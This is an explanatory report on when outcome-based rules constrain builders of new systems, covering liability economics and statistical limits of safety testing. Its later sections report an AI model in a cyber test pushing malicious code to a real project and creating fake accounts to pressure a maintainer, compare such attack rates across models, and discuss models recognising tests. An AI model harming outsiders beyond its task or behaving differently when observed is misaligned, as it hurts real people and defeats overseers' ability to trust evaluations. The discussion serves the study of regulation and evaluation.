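# When outcome-based rules constrain the builders of new systems, and when they need prescribed checks

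## What is an outcome rule, and what does it leave undecided?

An outcome rule is a legal requirement that states the result a product or system must achieve, but leaves open how to achieve it and how to check that it has been achieved. Specialists in regulation mostly call such rules "performance standards". Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, point out that the Code of Hammurabi already required house builders to make walls solid and shipbuilders to make ships tight. Modern lawmakers apply outcome rules to cars, factories, weapons and, lately, artificial intelligence. In this report, a builder is whoever designs or develops the system, whether a company or a state with its contractors. An outcome rule sometimes changes what builders do before anything goes wrong, but sometimes has very little effect until somebody also prescribes a way of checking.

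Three outcome rules now in force or about to be:

- **Products.** The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, software included. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.
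- **Weapons.** A new weapon must be usable in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to assess this.
- **AI models.** Under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models) must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". These are, roughly, risks of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights on a scale that affects the whole European market.

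An engineer could agree with every word of these and still not know what to measure.

### Five decisions between a sentence and a check

To turn an outcome rule into a check, somebody has to decide what quantity to measure, what value counts as a pass, how to measure it, who measures it, and what happens to a builder whose system fails. The first four decisions make up a verification procedure, and the fifth gives the builder a reason to care about it.

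A limit on a pollutant is the easy case. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese, treats an emissions limit as the model of an outcome rule: the firm must stay below a level and may use any method it likes. Suppose that a car may emit no more than 50 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. (The figure and the arrangements below are an illustration, not any country's current law.)

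| Decision | Limit on a car's nitrogen oxides | "The model must be safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre | Blank |
| Threshold | 50 | Blank |
| Test method | A fixed sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory, with instruments on the exhaust | Blank |
| Who tests | The manufacturer; the regulator retests a sample of cars | Blank |
| What follows from failure | No approval for sale; a recall and a fine for cars already sold | Often a fine or damages, once somebody shows that the model was unsafe |

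Filling in the column does not guarantee a good rule, because regulators can choose the entries badly. American regulators once tested medicine containers only for whether children could open them. Adults struggled with the containers too, and many left them open, which put children at more risk of poisoning. Early air-bag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2015) also describes how Volkswagen evaded the US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with cars that met the limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. It concludes that this kind of regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured".

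Still, an engineer at a car company knows what number to hit. For "the model must be safe", even the first row is hard to fill in. The quantity might be the harm the model causes in actual use, how often it gives dangerous help when asked, or what it could do for an attacker who had stripped out its safeguards. These measures can rank models in opposite orders. For example, a very capable model that reliably refuses bad requests does well on the second and badly on the third. Nobody can sensibly discuss a threshold or a test until somebody picks one of these measures.

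A court or regulator cannot impose a penalty until it has made the other four decisions, even though the bottom right cell looks better than the rest. If nobody has made those decisions beforehand, the court or regulator will be making them about a model that is already in use.

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) gives a related list of ways in which outcome rules differ: how specific the outcome is, how close it is to the regulator's real goal, how performance is determined, and who must prove compliance. The burden of proof matters a good deal when the rule doesn't specify a test method. If nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe or unsafe, it stays off the market when the builder must prove safety, but is allowed on when the regulator must prove that it is unsafe.

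### The alternatives: prescriptive and management-based rules

Lawmakers who don't want to rely on an outcome rule have two main alternatives. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from a study of high-hazard industries, has examples that all fit one hazard, the escape of a dangerous chemical from a plant:

- A **prescriptive rule** requires a particular design, component or action: install this type of valve.
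- A **management-based rule** requires the firm to analyse its own risks, plan controls and document them, but leaves the content of the plan to the firm: set up and run a safety management programme.
- An **outcome rule** states the result: design and maintain the plant so that it does not release hazardous substances.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts the three types of rule by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. Management-based rules apply to planning, prescriptive rules to the actions the firm then takes, and outcome rules to the results.

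Management-based rules are the least familiar kind. In 1992 the US workplace safety regulator adopted one for plants that handle dangerous chemicals, as part of the American response to a 1984 accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, that killed more than 2,000 people. The rule requires firms to work out what could go wrong in their own processes, write procedures to reduce the risk, and make sure staff follow them.

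Food safety offers a more detailed example. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find microbes. From 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to identify the points in their own production where they could control a hazard, and to set a limit for each point. They also had to decide how to check each limit, how often to check it, and what to do when a reading exceeded it. These are nearly the same five decisions, but the firm makes them itself and puts them in writing, where an inspector can read them. The department can also take its own samples, and a firm that ships contaminated food is in violation however good its plan looks. But a regulator may lack the expertise to judge each firm's plan, which the National Academies list as a weakness of such rules.

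Outcome rules differ in how directly they target the harm people worry about. A cap on sulphur dioxide emissions limits one cause of damage, while a duty to avoid accidents targets the damage itself. The National Academies call the first "micro-ends" and the second "macro-ends", but both count as outcome rules here because they specify a result and leave the means open. The cap is easier to check, but it can miss harm from other causes.

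Real laws mix the types. American rules for passenger trains require a design in which parts of the car absorb the force of a crash, and they also set how much of the impact the car must absorb in tests. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers both to mitigate systemic risks and to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols", though it does not set out any protocol itself.

### Exact and vague outcomes

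Lawyers draw a different distinction, easily confused with this one, between precise "rules" (do not drive above 55 miles per hour) and vague "standards" (do not drive at an unreasonable speed). In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. How much detail the law contains is a separate question, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) again treats precision and timing separately.

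How exact a law is does not settle whether it governs results or actions. An outcome rule can be exact ("under 50 milligrams per kilometre") or vague ("safe"). Coglianese and colleagues give an example from the railways. A regulator could require that plants beside the track do not become a fire hazard or block the view, or it could require that they stay at least three feet away. Both are outcome rules, because the railway may cut, spray or pave as it pleases, but only the second can be checked with a tape measure. Prescriptive rules also range from exact ("install this valve") to vague ("install suitable valves"). The terms can be confusing, since regulation scholars call the 50-milligram limit a "performance standard" and Kaplow calls it a "rule".

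This distinction matters for arguments about AI law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a high-level principle, that the most advanced AI systems should be "safe and secure", with a specific rule, that developers must evaluate them for dangerous capabilities following a named protocol. The paper places the two at opposite ends of one spectrum, which is reasonable for its purposes. But moving from the principle to the rule makes the law more precise and also changes what it requires from a result to an action. Someone who wants AI law to be "more specific" might want only the added precision, with an exact outcome required and the method left to the developer. That option is often unavailable for AI, because it requires a quantity to measure and a threshold to set.

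An outcome rule can be as vague as "Be safe", which a writer for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, often heard described at the US Federal Aviation Administration as the purest performance standard. In Kaplow's terms that is a standard. Its content is settled late, so a builder has to design, test and release the system while guessing what it will require.

### What it means to constrain a builder

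An outcome rule *constrains* a builder if it changes the builder's decisions about design, testing or release before any harm occurs, and in the direction the rule intends. Assigning blame afterwards is not enough, nor is new documentation that leaves those decisions unchanged. For example, the US limits on nitrogen oxides affected Volkswagen's engineering, but for seven years they did not make the cars involved clean. The limits also led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

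A vague rule with a penalty attached can constrain people well. The National Academies give the example of the small sign that maintenance staff put out on a wet floor. No regulator has to order the sign, because the prospect of paying for somebody's broken hip is enough. But this is a very favourable case, since everybody knows the hazard and the remedy, and the remedy costs almost nothing. The National Academies also list reasons why the prospect of paying may not be enough. Firms may believe that the accident will not happen, bankruptcy or insurance may limit what they would pay, or the gain from misconduct may be larger than the penalty.

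Showing that a rule constrained a builder is harder than defining the rule, because it requires knowing what the builder would have done anyway, perhaps to please customers or protect its reputation. Good evidence of this kind is scarce. Coglianese and colleagues searched the literature and asked around for systematic studies comparing the effects of outcome rules with those of other kinds of rules, and found none. In 2017, Coglianese still described the reasons for favouring outcome rules as largely theoretical.

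### What makes a class of systems new

In this report, a class of systems is new when it has no accident record to learn from and no agreed test, and its builders cannot fully predict its behaviour. A hatchback built next year will still belong to an old class, because hatchbacks have decades of crash records and standard tests that every manufacturer knows.

Each of these conditions makes it harder to fill in the table. Without an accident record, a threshold is mostly a guess. Coglianese and colleagues note that even for ordinary pollutants, regulators sometimes have a poor understanding of how much harm a given dose does, which makes it hard to know where to set the limit. Without an agreed test, two builders can both say their systems passed and mean different things. If builders cannot predict how a system will behave, a pass in the laboratory is weaker evidence of what it will do outside.

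Advanced AI is the obvious example of a new technology. Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on the assumptions that its risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still at an early stage. They add that a model's capabilities can emerge during training without anyone intending or predicting them, though they acknowledge that some researchers doubt this. A technology should become less new as incidents accumulate and testers settle on methods. This may happen slowly when each generation can do things the last one could not, because the existing incident records and tests then cover only part of what the new system does.

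Some old industries have part of this problem. A regulator can put a continuous monitor on a smokestack, but cannot measure how well a nuclear plant avoids meltdowns, because meltdowns are too rare. Somebody has to predict the plant's performance from a model, and no model covers every scenario. One participant at the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarise worried that this invites "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models to suit themselves. The difficulty is mostly confined to rare catastrophes for reactors, but can extend to everyday harms for a new class of systems.

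## When should an outcome rule be enough on its own, in theory?

Suppose a law prohibits new systems from causing serious harm but doesn't prescribe how companies should check for it. Before releasing a system, a company that cares only about money will compare the cost of a check with the punishment it is likely to avoid by checking.

A check costs c. Without a check, the chance that the system causes harm is p0. With a check, and repairs to whatever it finds, the chance falls to p1. S is the sanction for causing harm (fines and damages together), and A is the builder's assets. A builder can't pay more than it has, so it stands to lose the smaller of the two, min(S, A). q is the chance that somebody notices the harm, traces it to the builder and makes the builder pay.

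A builder that skips the check expects to lose q × p0 × min(S, A). A builder that checks expects to lose c + q × p1 × min(S, A). So checking is the cheaper course when

q × (p0 − p1) × min(S, A) > c

This is a yes-or-no version of a model by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a party chooses how much to spend on care, x, to minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). Here p(x) is the chance of an accident given x, h is the harm and y is the party's assets. Damages in his model always equal the harm, whereas lawmakers can set S at any level.

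### A worked example

Suppose a check costs $40 million and cuts the risk of a $2 billion harm from 5% to 1%, and the sanction equals the harm. The check then prevents $80 million in expected harm, twice what it costs. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) calls such a precaution "cost-justified", and anyone who counted the victims' losses as well as the builder's would want the builder to take it.

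A builder with at least $2 billion saves q × $80 million by checking, so it checks only if q exceeds 0.5. That threshold is harder to meet than it may sound, because q is the share of such harms that people notice, times the share of those they trace to the builder, times the share of the resulting cases they win. If each share is 80%, q is 0.51 and checking is barely worth it, but if each is 75%, q is 0.42 and the builder doesn't check.

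If the builder instead has assets of $500 million, checking can save it at most 4% of that, or $20 million, which is half the price of the check. Since q can't be more than 1, no value of q makes the check worth its price.

In this example, the builder checks only if the sanction and the builder's assets both exceed $1 billion divided by q. If q is one tenth, both must exceed $10 billion, which is five times the harm.

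These figures are so large because the harm is rare. Suppose instead that a car company would certainly break a limit on exhaust emissions if it skipped its checks and certainly meet it if it ran them. Then p0 − p1 is 1 instead of 0.04, and the same $40 million check pays for itself once q × min(S, A) passes $40 million, rather than $1 billion. An outcome rule can therefore work against a frequent violation with penalties that would be too small to work against a rare catastrophe.

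### Raising the penalty

If builders often escape punishment, an obvious answer is to impose heavier penalties on those who don't. Shavell (2005) gives the formula in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field. If an injurer pays only with probability q, damages should equal the harm divided by q. For a harm of $2 billion and a q of 0.4, damages of $5 billion bring the builder's expected payment back up to $2 billion, and the builder runs the check. On this reasoning, a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay more than one that does the same damage in plain view.

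Somebody has to estimate q, which is hard because the records omit harms that nobody noticed or traced. If the estimate is too low, the penalty will be too high and builders will waste money on caution. For example, a check might cost $100 million and prevent $80 million of expected harm by lowering the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points. It would not be worth running, but a builder sure to pay $5 billion for an accident would run it anyway, because it would save 4% of $5 billion, or $200 million, in expected penalties.

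The other problem is that raising damages has no effect once they exceed the builder's assets. The builder with $500 million can lose no more from a $5 billion judgment than from a $2 billion one. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and propose distinguishing them. That seems right, because higher damages are a remedy only for disappearing defendants, those who may escape liability.

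### The judgment-proof problem

A builder is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages that a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out what follows. Someone with $30,000 regards an accident that creates $100,000 of liability as no worse than one that creates $30,000. His larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is thinking of building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may also build a plant that nobody should have built at all. (Actual insolvencies come up later, with product liability.)

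The size of the problem depends on the kind of liability. The formula above assumes strict liability, under which the builder pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the builder pays only if it took less care than the court thinks was due. If courts regard the check as due care, a builder that checks owes nothing even when harm follows, so checking removes its whole 5% risk of liability instead of reducing it by four points. In the example, q then has to exceed only 0.4 for the builder to check or, if punishment is certain, its assets have to exceed only $800 million instead of $1 billion. The builder with $500 million still doesn't check, because 5% of its assets is $25 million, which is less than the check costs.

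But a court needs much more information to apply the negligence rule. Under strict liability, as Shavell points out, it needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care would have been best and how much the builder took. The standard can't include any part of the builder's care that the court can't observe, so the builder has no legal reason to take that kind of care. If there is no agreed test for a system, the court has to work out both levels of care after the accident.

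A negligence rule also has little effect on the decision to release. In the example, a builder that has done the check pays for none of the remaining $20 million of expected harm to other people (1% of $2 billion). So it will release a product that earns it $10 million after the cost of the check, even though the expected harm is twice that.

Insurance seems to solve this problem. Assume that punishment is certain and that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. Full cover for the $2 billion then costs $100 million per system if the builder hasn't checked the system and $20 million if it has. The check costs $40 million but lowers the premium by $80 million, so even the $500 million builder runs it.

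Unfortunately that builder won't buy the policy. Going without both insurance and the check costs it $25 million on average, while the check plus the cheaper premium costs $60 million, because most of the premium would cover losses the builder was never going to bear. So the law would have to make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe the care and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer can easily verify that a plant has installed a safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its operators, and then the premium is the same whether the training is good or bad. Compulsory insurance therefore shifts the checking to the insurer, who may be better at it than a court or a regulator but still needs precautions it can observe.

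Another of Shavell's remedies is a tax equal to the expected harm. A firm with $100,000 can't pay for $1 million of damage, but if the chance of that damage is 1%, it can pay a $10,000 tax in advance. However, the tax office has to know that the chance is 1%. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets is simpler, but it shuts out small firms whose products would have been worth the risk. Courts can also hold a bigger company liable for a smaller one it partly controls, such as a contractor for its subcontractor. This helps when the bigger company can see and influence what the smaller one does.

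### Liability or regulation: Shavell's four factors

The alternative is to tell builders what to do before any harm happens. In Shavell (1983), *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a journal in 1984, four things decide between the two approaches:

- whether the private parties or the public authority know more about the risk;
- whether the parties could pay in full for the harm;
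- whether they might escape being sued;
- what each approach costs to administer.

He uses "liability" to mean an outcome rule that courts enforce after harm. In his formal model, "regulation" is a required level of care, which makes it a prescriptive rule. An outcome rule that a regulator enforces by testing products before sale is neither, so his comparison doesn't settle when such a rule would work.

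Ordinary accidents favour liability on all four counts. If somebody chops down a tree in the back garden and it lands on the neighbour's garage, no authority could have known much about the tree or the garage. The person who cut it down can probably pay for the damage, and it's clear who is responsible. In nuclear accidents and asbestos cases, by contrast, damages can exceed what the firms own, and a patient's lung cancer might come from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. The harm may also take years to appear, or be spread so widely that no single victim finds it worth suing.

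Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect the careful and the careless alike. If the threat of liability made everyone take proper care, and proper care prevented all harm, the courts would never have to act.

Shavell uses a numerical example, with invented figures, to examine how much liability can weaken before regulation does better. The harm a party would cause in an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Each party knows its own figure but the regulator doesn't, so the regulator has to require the same spending on care from everyone. The best single amount is $86.12, which is too much for the safer parties and too little for the more dangerous ones.

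| Assets of each party | Chance of being sued | Better of the two alone | Best required minimum if combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12, with liability adding nothing |

Liability still does better than regulation in the middle row, even though more than a third of injurers escape suit and some couldn't pay in full. This is because the parties know things about their own risks that the regulator doesn't. That advantage is a reason to use outcome rules even when liability gives imperfect incentives. In the first two rows, it works better still to set a fairly low required minimum for everybody and let liability push the more dangerous parties above it.

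The argument from knowledge is weaker than it looks for a new class of systems, because the builder may not know how likely its system is to cause harm, even though it surely knows more than a regulator about how it made the system. The builder can find out more easily than a regulator can, but the rule has to give it a reason to do so.

### Coglianese and Lazer: can anyone assess the result?

Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms can usually work out how to reduce a harm more cheaply than the government can, but have no particular wish to do so or to share what they know. The choice among the three types of rule then depends mainly on whether the regulator can assess the results of a firm's activity at reasonable cost, and whether the industry is uniform, meaning that most firms operate in similar ways and the technology is stable over time.

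| | Uniform industry | Varied or fast-changing industry |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator can assess results cheaply | Outcome or prescriptive rule | Outcome rule |
| Regulator can't assess results cheaply | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

A prescriptive rule suits a uniform industry because the regulator can find one good solution and require it everywhere. In a varied industry, the same requirement is wasteful for some firms and too weak for others, which is the problem with the $86.12 above. An outcome rule avoids this by letting each firm find its own method, but the regulator must be able to tell whether that method worked.

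The regulator can measure a close proxy instead of the harm itself. For example, it can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the plant, without a detector on the chimney. But the assessment has to come early enough to be useful. A rule that a dam must not collapse is hard to enforce beforehand, even though everybody can see a collapse once it happens. Similarly, the US Department of Agriculture sets limits on bacteria in meat, but it can test only so many samples, and some meat has to ship before the laboratory results are back. Coglianese and Lazer say this is why the limits can only supplement the meat plants' own plans.

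New systems mostly belong in the bottom right of the table because they have no agreed test and keep changing. That is the theoretical case for management-based rules for AI, which a later section takes up. Coglianese and Lazer are cautious about that cell, though. A management-based rule goes there largely because the other two types of rule would do badly. If the regulator can't tell whether a plan is good, firms will write the one that costs them least.

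### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the builder knows p0, but the check is often how the builder would find it out. In the example, a builder that puts its unchecked risk at 2.5%, when it is really 5%, thinks the check will save only $30 million and so skips it, even with ample assets and certain punishment. Shavell considers a related case, in which parties misjudge how much harm they could do. Those who underestimate it take even less care than they otherwise would, while overestimating it can make up for weak incentives, sometimes so fully that no regulation is needed. His remedy for underestimation is a better-informed regulator. With a new technology, the regulator may know no more than the builder, but requiring the check could still help because both would learn from it.

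A builder under an outcome rule might also avoid testing its product, because a bad result may oblige it to delay or redesign something that might have caused no trouble. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this kind of choice with a firm deciding whether to study its own operations. Suppose the study has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study finds a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator would then force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million, the study is worth minus $100,000 and the firm won't do it.

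Requiring companies to look for improvements can be enough to get them to make some. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to analyse their use and plan reductions, but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. These were presumably the projects that also saved them money.

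The cost of checking, c, is also hard to estimate. If no suitable test exists, c includes the cost of inventing one, which competitors can then copy for free. Participants at the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarise noted that some firms, especially small ones, would rather be told exactly what to do than pay to work out how to meet a general target.

Delay can also make checking unprofitable. If checking holds up the release and loses the builder another $50 million in sales, its total cost is $90 million, but it saves the builder only $80 million even when punishment is certain. Much of that $50 million may go to rivals, so society loses less than the builder does. Requiring every competitor to check removes most of this disadvantage. An outcome rule also applies to everyone, but a builder that checks may still lose sales to rivals that don't.

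Reputation, insurers and professional norms can also lead a builder to check a system when the formula predicts it wouldn't. A food company known for making people ill won't last long, whatever the courts do. Insurers may insist on precautions, and many engineers would test a system because they think it's their job. But reputation, like punishment, depends on somebody tracing the harm, and Coglianese and Lazer observe that people often can't trace contaminated food to a particular plant. Reputation also doesn't fully solve the judgment-proof problem, because a company worth $500 million can't lose more than that in total, whether to angry customers or to a court. Professional norms don't have these limits, since a conscientious engineer would test a system even without expecting to be caught for skipping the tests.

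States that build weapons fit the formula badly. They don't go bankrupt as companies do, so A hardly matters, but often no court can hear a claim against them, and then q is close to zero. If a bare outcome rule makes a state check its weapons, the reason is probably something other than the threat of liability, such as commanders who want weapons that hit the right target or military lawyers who take the law seriously.

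### Conditions to look for

In theory, an outcome rule should be enough on its own when the following conditions hold. The conditions are partly interchangeable, since a strong reputation can make up for weak courts, and a large penalty can make up for a low chance of being penalized if the builder has the money to pay. Where the conditions fail, a prescribed check will help only if somebody knows what to prescribe.

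- Somebody can tell at reasonable cost whether the system has met the rule, ideally before it does harm.
- When it does harm, people usually notice, trace the harm to the builder and make the builder answer for it.
- The builder stands to lose a lot and is able to pay, and the rarer the harm, the more it must stand to lose.
- The builder has a roughly correct idea of the risk, and knows of a check that would reduce it.
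- The check costs the builder less, including any delay, than the losses it expects to avoid.
- The builder does better by finding a problem and fixing it than by not looking.

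## Can anyone measure whether an AI system meets the rule before it does harm?

To judge whether a system is safe enough to release, a regulator can test it many times and count the failures. Frequent failures probably show that it isn't safe enough, but a regulator who sees no failures has learned less than most people would expect.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and no trial affects any other. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit on p, statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

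(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 trials takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

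A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so a tester who sees one needs about 470,000 trials instead of 300,000. One in 100,000 isn't a very demanding standard for a popular product, because a model that handles 10 million requests a day could meet it and still fail 100 times a day.

### The example of self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would mean waiting for about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take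 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Injuries are more common and therefore easier to study, though a safer car takes longer to measure because it has fewer of them. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

Since then, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, has almost reached RAND's minimum mileage. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Using crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on similar streets, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody (about 3 instead of 58). Analysts caution that the cars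 drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped (Quartz, 2026).

This is strong evidence about injuries, but deaths are still hard to assess separately. At the national rate for human drivers, there would have been only about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of RAND's minimum.

The evidence also came from carrying passengers on public roads, so a regulator couldn't have used it to decide whether to allow the first cars. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to decide when its cars are ready. By 2015, Google's test fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles, nearly always with trained operators ready to take over, which was too few to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. A gradual release can at least limit how many people are exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates.

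### Where AI strains the formula

The 3/n formula assumes that the test cases come from the conditions of use, the trials are independent, the system doesn't change after testing, and it behaves the same way in testing as in use.

Test miles on city streets are a fair sample of later driving on the same streets. It's harder to sample what people will ask a general-purpose model, partly because the exact wording matters. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Stanovsky, Keydar, Perl and Habba that made small changes to the format of harmful requests without changing their meaning. The changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A test that uses only one version of each request can miss failures that users will find by accident.

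Direct evidence also shows that tests look different from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers beat that developer's older ones. The result suggests that current tests are poor samples of real use, even if no model uses this ability to game a test, which is what people mostly worry about.

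Test trials aren't fully independent when testers reuse scenarios. If they write 100 scenarios and run each one ten times, they have the equivalent of between 100 and 1,000 independent trials, depending on how often repeated runs of a scenario turn out the same way. Failures in use aren't independent either, because once somebody finds a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, anyone can use it on every copy of the model.

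The third assumption is that the system stays the same. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that RAND's reasoning assumes no change in the car or in how people use it. AI developers often update their models, and customers connect those models to new tools. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that agents (AI systems that work through many steps and use tools) also adapt their behaviour during a task, so a tester has to specify their tools and starting files as well as the request. Strictly, each update sets n back to zero. Old results are surely still informative after a small update, but the formula doesn't measure how informative.

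### Models that recognise tests

Some cars have recognised emissions tests because engineers programmed them to. AI models can recognise tests without anyone intending it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the institute had left it with access to the real internet. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated, real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

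*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
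| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic seems to have fixed the problem after Mythos 5, but the institute couldn't tell whether the newer Claude models were better behaved or just better at spotting the test. In their written reasoning, the newer models said they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

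GPT-6 Astra's figure may instead be too high. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt, it might attack less often in real use.

A model that scored zero could still have a true rate above zero. For Opus 5.5, the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of 1% if all 300 runs were independent. But they were three runs each of 100 scenarios, and if runs of the same scenario always turned out the same way, the bound would be 3%. Mythos 5.1's 0.3% represents a single run, so the table gives no real reason to think that Opus 5.5 is safer. When GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was that the attack looked impractical, rather than harmful or outside the task, so it might well attack an easier target.

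A model can pass a test that only asks it questions and still do harm, so testers need to watch what it does. The institute also replayed the July incident in simulation, adding to Mythos 5's notes up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. As more were added, Mythos 5 more often agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued to attack in every run, even with all 16.

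Realistic tests can put real people at risk. The July test showed what Mythos 5 would do to real people because it could reach them. A simulation protects people, but the model may recognise that it is in one.

Researchers don't agree on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts from its newer model Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

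*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also describes a possible remedy from Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A tester would need access to the model's internals to do this. However, at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

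### A proposal to certify failure rates

Levy and Perl want the law to state an acceptable failure rate and a statistical procedure for checking it. Their example is a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian.

1. A public authority sets the acceptable failure rate, δ. The example borrows a figure from aviation, one failure in a billion operating hours. Levy and Perl compare this choice to setting a speed limit, since it depends on how much risk society will accept.
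2. With advice from the developer, the authority also sets the range of conditions that the certificate will cover, ε. In the example these are glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and each gets a share of the permitted risk that takes account of how often cars encounter it.
3. The developer draws a random sample of images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered versions of each image within ε.
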